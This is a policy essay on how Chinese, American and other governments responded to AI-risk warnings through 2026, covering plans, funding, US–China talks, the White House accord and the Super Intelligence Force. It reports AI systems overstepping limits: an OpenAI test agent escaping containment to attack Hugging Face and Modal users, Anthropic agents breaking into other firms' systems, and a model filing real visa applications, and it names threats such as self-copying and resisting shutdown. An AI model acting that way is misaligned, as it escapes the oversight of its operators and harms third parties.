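Apart from the United States, only China had companies near the frontier in 2023, so a race between states would have required China to take part. Chinese officials could read the same open letters as the Americans and follow the same Senate hearings. They publish less about their reasons than American officials do, so outsiders have to infer their thinking from plans, budgets and carefully worded accounts of meetings.

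### The plan of 2017

China had set out to lead the world in AI six years before the warnings. Its cabinet, the State Council, released a national AI plan on 20 July 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Under the plan, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the world's most advanced by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and generally lead the world in theory, technology and applications by 2030 (China Justice Observer, *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The goal that attracted most attention abroad was to become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (translated in Triolo and Goodrich, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, 2018).

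Triolo and Goodrich noted that China's technology companies had invested heavily long before the government set any targets. Officials had also just watched AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best players of Go, a highly prestigious game in China. Seeing a convincing product seems to have prompted them to act in 2017, much as ChatGPT later prompted governments to act.

Beijing had already promised to spend on AI in its 2017 plan, so later Chinese spending is poor evidence that warnings start a race. The plan's goal was as broad as the one in Trump's later Action Plan, and China could reach it without AGI.

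### What Beijing did after the warnings

China's leaders gave their first sign of interest in AGI on 28 April 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement. The Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence" and preventing its risks. The Chinese phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. The Politburo did not mention extinction, and ChatGPT is a likelier reason for its interest than the pause letter.

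On 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the party's national security commission, which called for better governance of AI security. Officials must have planned the meeting before the statement was published. Their wording is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about models escaping control or criticising the party.

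Some of the warnings came from Chinese scientists. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, signed the extinction statement, and so did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 18 July 2023 Zeng raised the risk of human extinction at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, where China's ambassador also spoke. According to ETO AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), the ambassador's requests included putting safety and human control first, giving developing countries equal access to AI, and having the Council study AI's effect on conflict.

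Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In the official text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and that governing it "bears on the future of humanity". The initiative called for equal emphasis on development and security, and opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", a line quoted in IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Xi launched it the day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, so that complaint was clearly aimed at the United States.

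Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, attended the Bletchley summit, where China joined the declaration on catastrophic harm. Attending gave China a place in discussions that it had accused others of trying to close, and it would probably have wanted that place whatever it thought about the risk of extinction.

The strongest domestic signal came in July 2024 from the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee that sets the direction of economic policy. The Central Committee resolved to create a system for supervising AI safety, and listed this alongside measures on food, medicines, biosecurity and cyberattacks. A study guide for officials warned against unrestrained growth at the expense of safety. In August, The Economist asked whether Xi was an "AI doomer". One clause in a long resolution was weak evidence for that, but it did make AI safety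 part of the bureaucracy's work.

In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee published a framework for AI safety that closely resembled the 2023 warnings. Its list of future risks included systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from people, all of which Yudkowsky and Bengio also feared. The framework was guidance that companies did not have to follow.

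China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It is a network of existing universities and research bodies, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It can represent China abroad, but it began with a weaker mandate to test models than the British institute had.

China was already drafting binding rules for chatbots before the extinction statement. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. On paper this is a stronger restraint than anything in Biden's executive order, because officials can keep a product off the market. They use that power mainly to control what chatbots say about politics. Still, the rules show that Beijing will delay its own companies'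 products for reasons it cares about, even while competing with America.

### Chips, computers and "AI Plus"

Chinese spending grew throughout this period. In October 2023, ten days before Xi announced his initiative, six ministries set a target of 300 exaflops (3 × 10^20 operations per second) of computing power for the whole country by 2025, about 50% more than it had that summer. Biden's order would require a report on any single data centre above 10^20 operations per second, so China's national target was only about three times the US reporting threshold for one site. The comparison is rough because the two governments may have been counting different kinds of arithmetic.

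In May 2024 the government raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the third phase of its national chip fund, more than the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The fund dates from 2014 and supports the semiconductor industry in general. The obvious reason for a bigger third phase was that America had stopped selling China its best chips. A separate national fund for AI followed in January 2025, with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The state-owned Bank of China then promised AI companies a further 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years. If Beijing was responding to an American move, it was to Stargate, a private project whose backers announced $500 billion in the same month.

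China still depends on foreign computing power. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from data centres it rents abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The United States moved against both in November 2026. A crash AI programme that relied on rented foreign machines would be hard to keep secret, or even to keep running.

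In August 2025 the State Council published China's main AI policy of the year, the "AI Plus" plan, which aims to put AI into science, manufacturing, shops, public services and government. Its targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials could meet those targets with existing models, and progress towards AGI would not count towards them.

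### Whether Beijing wants AGI

China specialists disagree about the leadership's goals. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have argued for years that China is seriously pursuing AGI and that Americans miss it because they look only at large language models. They point to work on brain-inspired systems and robots, local plans that name AGI as a goal, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national governments have supported since 2020.

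Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently discussed AGI in public. Liang has long described it as his company's purpose. But his ambitions do not establish what Xi wants, just as Altman's did not make AGI the policy of the United States.

Specialists who disagree, such as Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, think China's leaders are mainly interested in applications that would strengthen its industry. They can cite the "AI Plus" initiative, the funding for chips, and a Politburo session in April 2025 at which Xi called for AI development to focus on applications, though he also spoke of unprecedented risks. In their view, the Politburo's phrase of April 2023 was a passing reference to chatbots.

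China's demand for chips should help decide between them, since a government rushing to AGI would take every good chip it could get. The evidence is mixed. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best processor they may buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. Yet Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests two months earlier. Both accounts are consistent with a government that wants a large and independent AI industry and is willing to wait for it. Bessent also had a reason to play down Chinese demand, because he was defending the sales.

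The published record better fits the view that China is concentrating on applications. No Chinese document in that record sets up a single AGI project, sets a deadline for AGI or concentrates the country's chips in one laboratory, as a crash programme would. Beijing seems to let companies and a few institutes pursue AGI while it pushes everyone else to use existing AI. A secret programme remains possible, and outsiders would probably find it harder to detect in China than in America.

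American beliefs about China may matter more than which camp is right, because a race can begin when one country is mistaken about the other. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) takes an AGI race between the two countries as its setting, although its editors set no common definition of a race and cite an article that counts five separate ones. One contributor, Karl Mueller, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whether or not they are right. The American commission that called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024 had published no evidence of a Chinese one.

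### Talks with Washington

Talks are a weak form of restraint at best, but two governments that both thought AGI would decide everything would have little reason to hold them. The main meetings were these:

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | In writing? | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Separate accounts only | AI risk for Washington, steadier relations for Beijing |
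| Lima, November 2024 | People control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Nuclear crisis management |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold a dialogue | China confirmed it | More capable models |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Yes, in two versions | Crisis management, after AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People involved in major military decisions | No | Military crisis management |

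The Geneva talks are the response most plausibly traced to the 2023 warnings. Biden and Xi agreed to them near San Francisco two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and the delegations met on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's delegation was mainly led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with support from the science ministry and other agencies. Geopolitechs compares Beijing's approach to the earlier climate talks, which served partly to keep relations steady. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about chip controls, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

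In Lima that November, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* adds that a Chinese summary said the same, and that Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to hold any talks on nuclear arms. America had adopted the same rule for its own weapons in 2022, before ChatGPT. A false alarm from ordinary software could start a nuclear war, so a government could want this agreement without believing in AGI.

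Official talks on AI then lapsed. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without any. Meanwhile, Beijing built its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, which Trump did not attend, and called AI a "public good for the international community" (Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025)). The organization began in July 2026 with 29 member countries and no major Western democracy, Roytburg reports. That month, Xi gave the keynote address at a conference in Shanghai, with a title about a "just and equitable" system of AI governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026)). He devoted one of the speech's four parts to safety,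 and asked for early warning systems and for AI that stays "under human control".

China and the United States resumed talks because of new AI models. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a Chinese spokesman confirmed on the 19th that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent said that models were improving in sudden jumps, citing Anthropic's Mythos, and that the two countries should keep them away from "non-state actors". Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

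That summer, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the American platform Hugging Face, whose engineers fought them off with help from an open Chinese model. On the weekend of 19 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

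Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system a few days later, on 23 September. Bessent had already made his proposal, so Amodei's speech cannot have prompted it. Roytburg also thought Xi was echoing the Council's speakers when he said at the White House that AI must always be "under human control". But Xi had used almost the same words in July, and his ambassador had asked for human control in 2023. By 2026 this was standard wording in Chinese statements. It may have come from the early warnings or from the Communist Party's general preference for control.

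Trump and Xi agreed on the AI communication channel and the dialogue that week. The White House text used "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI of every kind, and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese version used "AI" and "in November" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In the American text, the dialogue covers both the risks and the benefits of the technology (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, Korea Times, 2026). That text did not specify which incidents would require a call or how much each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

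People compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and the comparison is fair, since Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after setting up their hotline in 1963. The American and Chinese militaries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

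Bessent wanted the dialogue to go further, and said on 10 November he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Testing is the agenda item closest to what the 2023 witnesses had asked for.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced on television that they had agreed people should "always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency reported that Xi proposed working together so that AI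 "remains under human control". *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, and that neither government had explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the Lima one, but it is much weaker evidence of restraint, since only one side has described it and nobody can check it. Both militaries also want the speed that AI offers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military hopes to act faster than its adversaries with AI, and the Pentagon had announced plans in September for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that a limit would be hard to verify because civilian and military AI are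 often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and commercial secrets.

None of these agreements limits what either country may build, and none mentions extinction. Bessent said that the rule on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that America had to stay ahead. Trump wanted "moderate regulations" and joint guardrails, but added that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. China's commerce ministry complained that America's new chip restrictions broke the leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium and other minerals that chipmakers need. The two presidents were due to meet again in Florida in December.

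## What governments do once they take the danger seriously

The fear that warnings start a race is about what officials do once they believe them. Some officials in London and Washington came to believe that people might lose control of AI, or that something like AGI was only a few years off. Their later actions are better evidence than the conduct of Vance, who dismissed the warnings, or Xi, whose view of them outsiders can only guess.

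### Belief at the top

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Prime Minister, said more about extinction than most leaders had. In a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, he repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning and said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also told people that they need not be "losing sleep" over this yet. He announced the AI Safety Institute but declined to "rush to regulate", arguing that nobody understood the technology well enough to write sensible laws. The institute was a modest precaution against a danger he considered real but unlikely, and a leader that calm about the danger was unlikely to order a crash programme or a ban.

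Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, took AGI more seriously, though he disliked the term. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable AI, probably during Trump's second term. He thought staying ahead was fundamental to American security, and recalled President Kennedy's argument that America had to lead in space to help decide whether space became peaceful. He also pointed out that the Defense Department had paid for earlier revolutionary technologies but not this one.

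Buchanan's account supports about half of the fear that warning governments starts a race. Biden's White House expected something close to AGI and wanted America to get there first. It used chip controls and help for data centres to pursue this, but left companies to build the technology. Buchanan based his argument mostly on how fast models were improving, so the public warnings may have had little influence on his belief.

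Few legislators had taken the danger seriously by mid-2026. An advocate who runs a think tank that briefs officials on these risks counted 39 members of Congress, about 7 per cent, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats may include some who discussed AGI without fearing it. The advocate also claims that the number doubles roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, five members in early 2023 would have become some 800 by mid-2026, more than the 535 in Congress, so the fast growth must be recent if it is real.

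### The lawmakers ControlAI briefed

ControlAI has tried to convince legislators that the danger is real. Its staff write to legislators, many of whom have never taken an interest in AI, to ask for a meeting. There they explain what Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies have said about extinction, and ask for public support. In 2025 the group reported that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. Those who sign its statement agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

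By July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers had backed the campaign, as Ahmed reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). They make up less than a tenth of the two Houses of Parliament. ControlAI also works in Germany, Canada and the United States. In Canada, one employee persuaded MPs from several parties to go on record, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, according to the advocate who gave the figures for Congress.

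ControlAI is the main source on its own briefings. The lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than the rest, and outsiders cannot easily tell how many attended a briefing and declined to sign. ControlAI also writes the statement they are asked to sign. A signature shows that a lawmaker will endorse a call for restraint, but not what they would do if they ran a ministry and controlled its budget. Some signatories might also have signed a petition for a British AGI project.

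Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards something they admitted could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". She said success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". She did not ask for a British superintelligence, but a minister could easily grant the investment and postpone the guardrails. The taskforce of April 2023 began with much the same mixture of aims.

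Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he recalled that scientists on the Manhattan Project had worried that their first test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found it extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. By contrast, he wrote, AI scientists say that no means of controlling superintelligence is in sight. He concluded that it is in no state's interest for anyone to build it.

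Browne, a former defence minister who spent his career on nuclear weapons, calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon the world has ever seen, but he wants nobody to have it because it would control itself. Unlike a bomb, it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. People who feared a race would have expected him to want it for his own side. But he had left the ministry many years earlier and was retiring from the Lords when he wrote, and Britain had little chance of building superintelligence first, so it would give up much less by renouncing the race than a country that expected to win.

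### Washington before the break-ins

The Trump administration had already chosen its approach to frontier AI when the worst incidents of 2026 became public. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government early access to their models. He had been due to sign a stricter draft in May, with a 90-day review period, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. He postponed signing after the industry and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, and the final order allows 30 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Anthropic praised it for strengthening America's leadership in AI.

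On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to:

- make the most advanced models from several companies available to their staff "without delay", and rewrite their purchasing rules within 120 days to allow it;
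- draw up a plan within 90 days for enough computing power, including high-security AI data centres and a test range;
- make sure through contracts that no company can switch off or alter a system that the military depends on;
- use the Genesis Mission, the science programme of 2025, to develop AI for national security;
- recruit a "strategic reserve" of outside AI experts whom the government can call on.

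He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against these policies. The Council on Foreign Relations explains in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that these are companies that keep limiting how the government may use their models. A company that refuses military work because it thinks its model is unsafe could therefore lose its other national security contracts.

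Trump's memorandum replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the companion framework and its ban on removing human control over nuclear weapons. The American promise to China on the same point remained in place. The privacy group EPIC described the change as removing guardrails (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). That is a little one-sided, because Trump also required agencies to test their systems and told them to prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable. He defined controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which is close to how safety researchers use the word.

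The June memorandum moves closer to a race than the 2025 orders did, because it gives the military and intelligence agencies a stake in having the best models and plans secure computers to run them. It still falls short of a crash programme. Trump did not mention AGI, set a budget or choose a single technical goal. He expected agencies mainly to buy their models from companies, but let them develop their own where commercial ones were inadequate. He also ordered a classified annex, which may contain more, though Biden's memorandum had one too.

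### Agents that got out

People who warned governments in 2023 asked officials to imagine an AI system getting out of control. In July 2026 this happened in a limited way, when an agent that OpenAI was testing left its secure area and attacked Hugging Face. Ahmed reports that the agent had been out for a week before OpenAI realised, by which time the FBI already knew about the attack. He also reports that the agent tried to compromise users of another company, Modal. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

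*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a more mundane mistake by another of Anthropic's models. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no breach of its systems.

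In September, Amodei called for companies to pace the development of new models and raised the danger of losing control of them. Hindustan Times reported in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* that Altman and Musk backed him. In July 2023, Amodei had asked senators to protect America's lead. The September call was a stronger warning because it asked for a slowdown that would lose its backers money. Officials could also now check part of it against real incidents.

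The incidents looked like hacking and careless paperwork, which governments already have procedures for, and did not show that AI could kill everyone. They also did not persuade President Trump. Hindustan Times reported that he repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them. So the warnings were stronger in the second trial than in the first, but the audience was less receptive, at least at the very top.

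### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and several others attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

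The companies promised four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks especially at cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems they were not meant to enter.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
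3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is roughly how companies listed on American stock exchanges oversee their accounts. They have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires those arrangements, and accountants work from common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the AI accord names no common auditor and no testing method. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a firm with weak controls could pass.

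The promise about computer systems clearly reflects the events of the summer, when OpenAI's agent did exactly what the companies now pledged to prevent. The accord also leaves room for stricter measures, because the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They did not promise to slow down, although the heads of three of the companies had supported a slower pace that month.

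On 3 December officials met the signatories again and set dates. Each company will hire its outside auditor by the end of 2026 and put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but they add no penalty for breaking it. Under the definitions used for the 2023 measures, the accord is voluntary restraint, like the commitments Biden obtained from many of the same companies.

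### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. He had said he would model it on the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term, but it is a committee of officials who have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Vance and the Defense Secretary are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

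Trump assigned the force to coordinate the government so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in a post reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He added that it would protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that coming second would increase both known and unidentified dangers, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would help America deal with them.

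None of the officials behind the American measures of 2025 had argued that America must get AI first because it was so dangerous. Clayton came close to arguing that after a summer of incidents and warnings. His remark is the best evidence so far that warning governments about AI can lead them to race for it, as people had feared.

But this is only one remark, and Clayton was thinking mainly of what adversaries might do with AI. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, being first helps only if whoever is ahead uses the time to make it safe, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner had proposed. Clayton didn't say he would do that. He was also describing an aim that Trump had insisted on, and Trump had wanted American primacy in AI since long before the break-ins.

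The force's work is milder than its name or Clayton's remark suggests. It has 120 days to produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its charter covers civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the costs of excessive regulation. It also covers whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards. The 120 days began at the first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the report is due around 12 February 2027.

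Before that meeting, the leaders told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They had just learned about Anthropic's visa applications. At the meeting they put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting system for companies. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training. Stan notes that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wondered whether the force would produce real protections or only publicity.

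The Justice Department formed its own task force under a memorandum of 13 October. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will go after foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memorandum lists people and organisations that might misuse AI, but prosecution is not much use against AI systems that act without anyone telling them to, as those in the summer's incidents did.

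The same administration was in office in June and October, before and after the break-ins, so its policies in those months are useful to compare. In June it was speeding up military adoption and inviting companies to share their models early. By mid-October it had added promises of outside audits, a demand for incident reports and a committee, but it had not announced a state laboratory, a budget for AGI or a takeover of any company. The new warnings therefore produced a little more restraint and much more talk of leadership. Three months is too short to rule out a later government project, but the response was smaller than we would expect if frightened governments react quickly.

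### What the midterm elections changed

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). From January 2027 they will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Senior House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has drafted a bill to make developers liable when an AI does something that would be illegal for a person.

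Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted Congress would pass a law tougher than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. He also thought Trump, who hates losing, might change his advisers and sign such a law.

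That last step is the doubtful one because Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. By Hashim's figures, Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override it. According to National Law Review, many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, partly because Democrats disagree among themselves about licences and liability. It gives better odds to bipartisan bills, such as those on children's safety and chip exports.

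The election was not a vote on extinction. International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres, nearly all of them hostile. Voters approved more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that 21 of these were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

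These measures, which came largely from people worried about their electricity bills, may slow American AI more than anything the warnings produced. Goldman Sachs told investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the data centre capacity that companies plan to add in America. But analysts whom Revell cites still expected spending on AI to hold up in 2027, and a company that cannot build in Ohio can build elsewhere.

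### States, Europe, Britain and the Security Council

American states have restrained AI companies more firmly than the federal government has. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical incidents. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will require reports within 72 hours. Trump had told his Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could have overridden them. According to National Law Review, the election has made this much less likely, so the states will probably keep setting the minimum requirements.

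The European Union already had a law on frontier models when the break-ins happened. The Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines in August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. The Union was also trying to catch up in AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for very large computing centres where Europeans could train advanced models, and that November it proposed postponing the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

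In Britain, a new Prime Minister appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. The appointment gives AI more weight in government but doesn't show what AI policies the government will adopt. The AI Security Institute still tests models only when companies agree, as Browne complained.

The UN Security Council could in principle pass a resolution binding on every state, but America and China can each veto it. The Council heard Amodei's request for a global alert system in September. Six days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews, but by late November he was talking about joint guardrails.

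| Government | To build its own capability | To restrain developers | Is the restraint binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administration | Faster military use, plans for secure computing | Early access, the accord, incident reports | No |
| US states and localities | Little | Incident reports, limits on data centres | Yes |
| European Union | €20 billion for computing centres | The AI Act | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Public supercomputers | Testing by agreement | No |
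| UN Security Council | None | Debate | No |

### Why some raced and some held back

Most governments with money to spend did some of both. None started a crash programme or stopped its companies from building more capable models. The warnings pushed governments in more than one direction, so it makes more sense to ask which officials leaned towards racing, and why.

How a government responds seems to depend heavily on its prospect of winning. Buchanan and Clayton worked for a country that was ahead, and both concluded that it had to stay ahead. Browne, whose country was far behind, wanted a ban. If this is the main difference, warning the British, Canadian or EU authorities carries little risk of starting a race. Almost all the danger lies in warning the American and Chinese governments, whose restraint would also matter most.

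But Congress doesn't fit this explanation. Cantwell and Trahan represent the same leading country as Clayton and read about the same incidents, yet they asked for audits, compulsory reports and liability. Party is part of the reason, since both are Democrats and Trump's party resists regulation, though the FRONTIER Act also has Republican support. Their jobs probably matter as well. An intelligence chief focuses on what adversaries may do, while a senator on the Commerce Committee deals with companies and their products. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had found the same split in how security agencies and civilian departments wrote about AI.

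Officials also had different dangers in mind. Clayton worried about what an adversary might do with AI, and a country can try to guard against that by getting the technology first. Browne worried about a system that no state could control, and saw nothing to gain from owning one. Samin had drawn much the same distinction for campaigners in 2023. The incidents of 2026 could support either view, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers has escaped its owner's control and also shown how useful it would be to an army.
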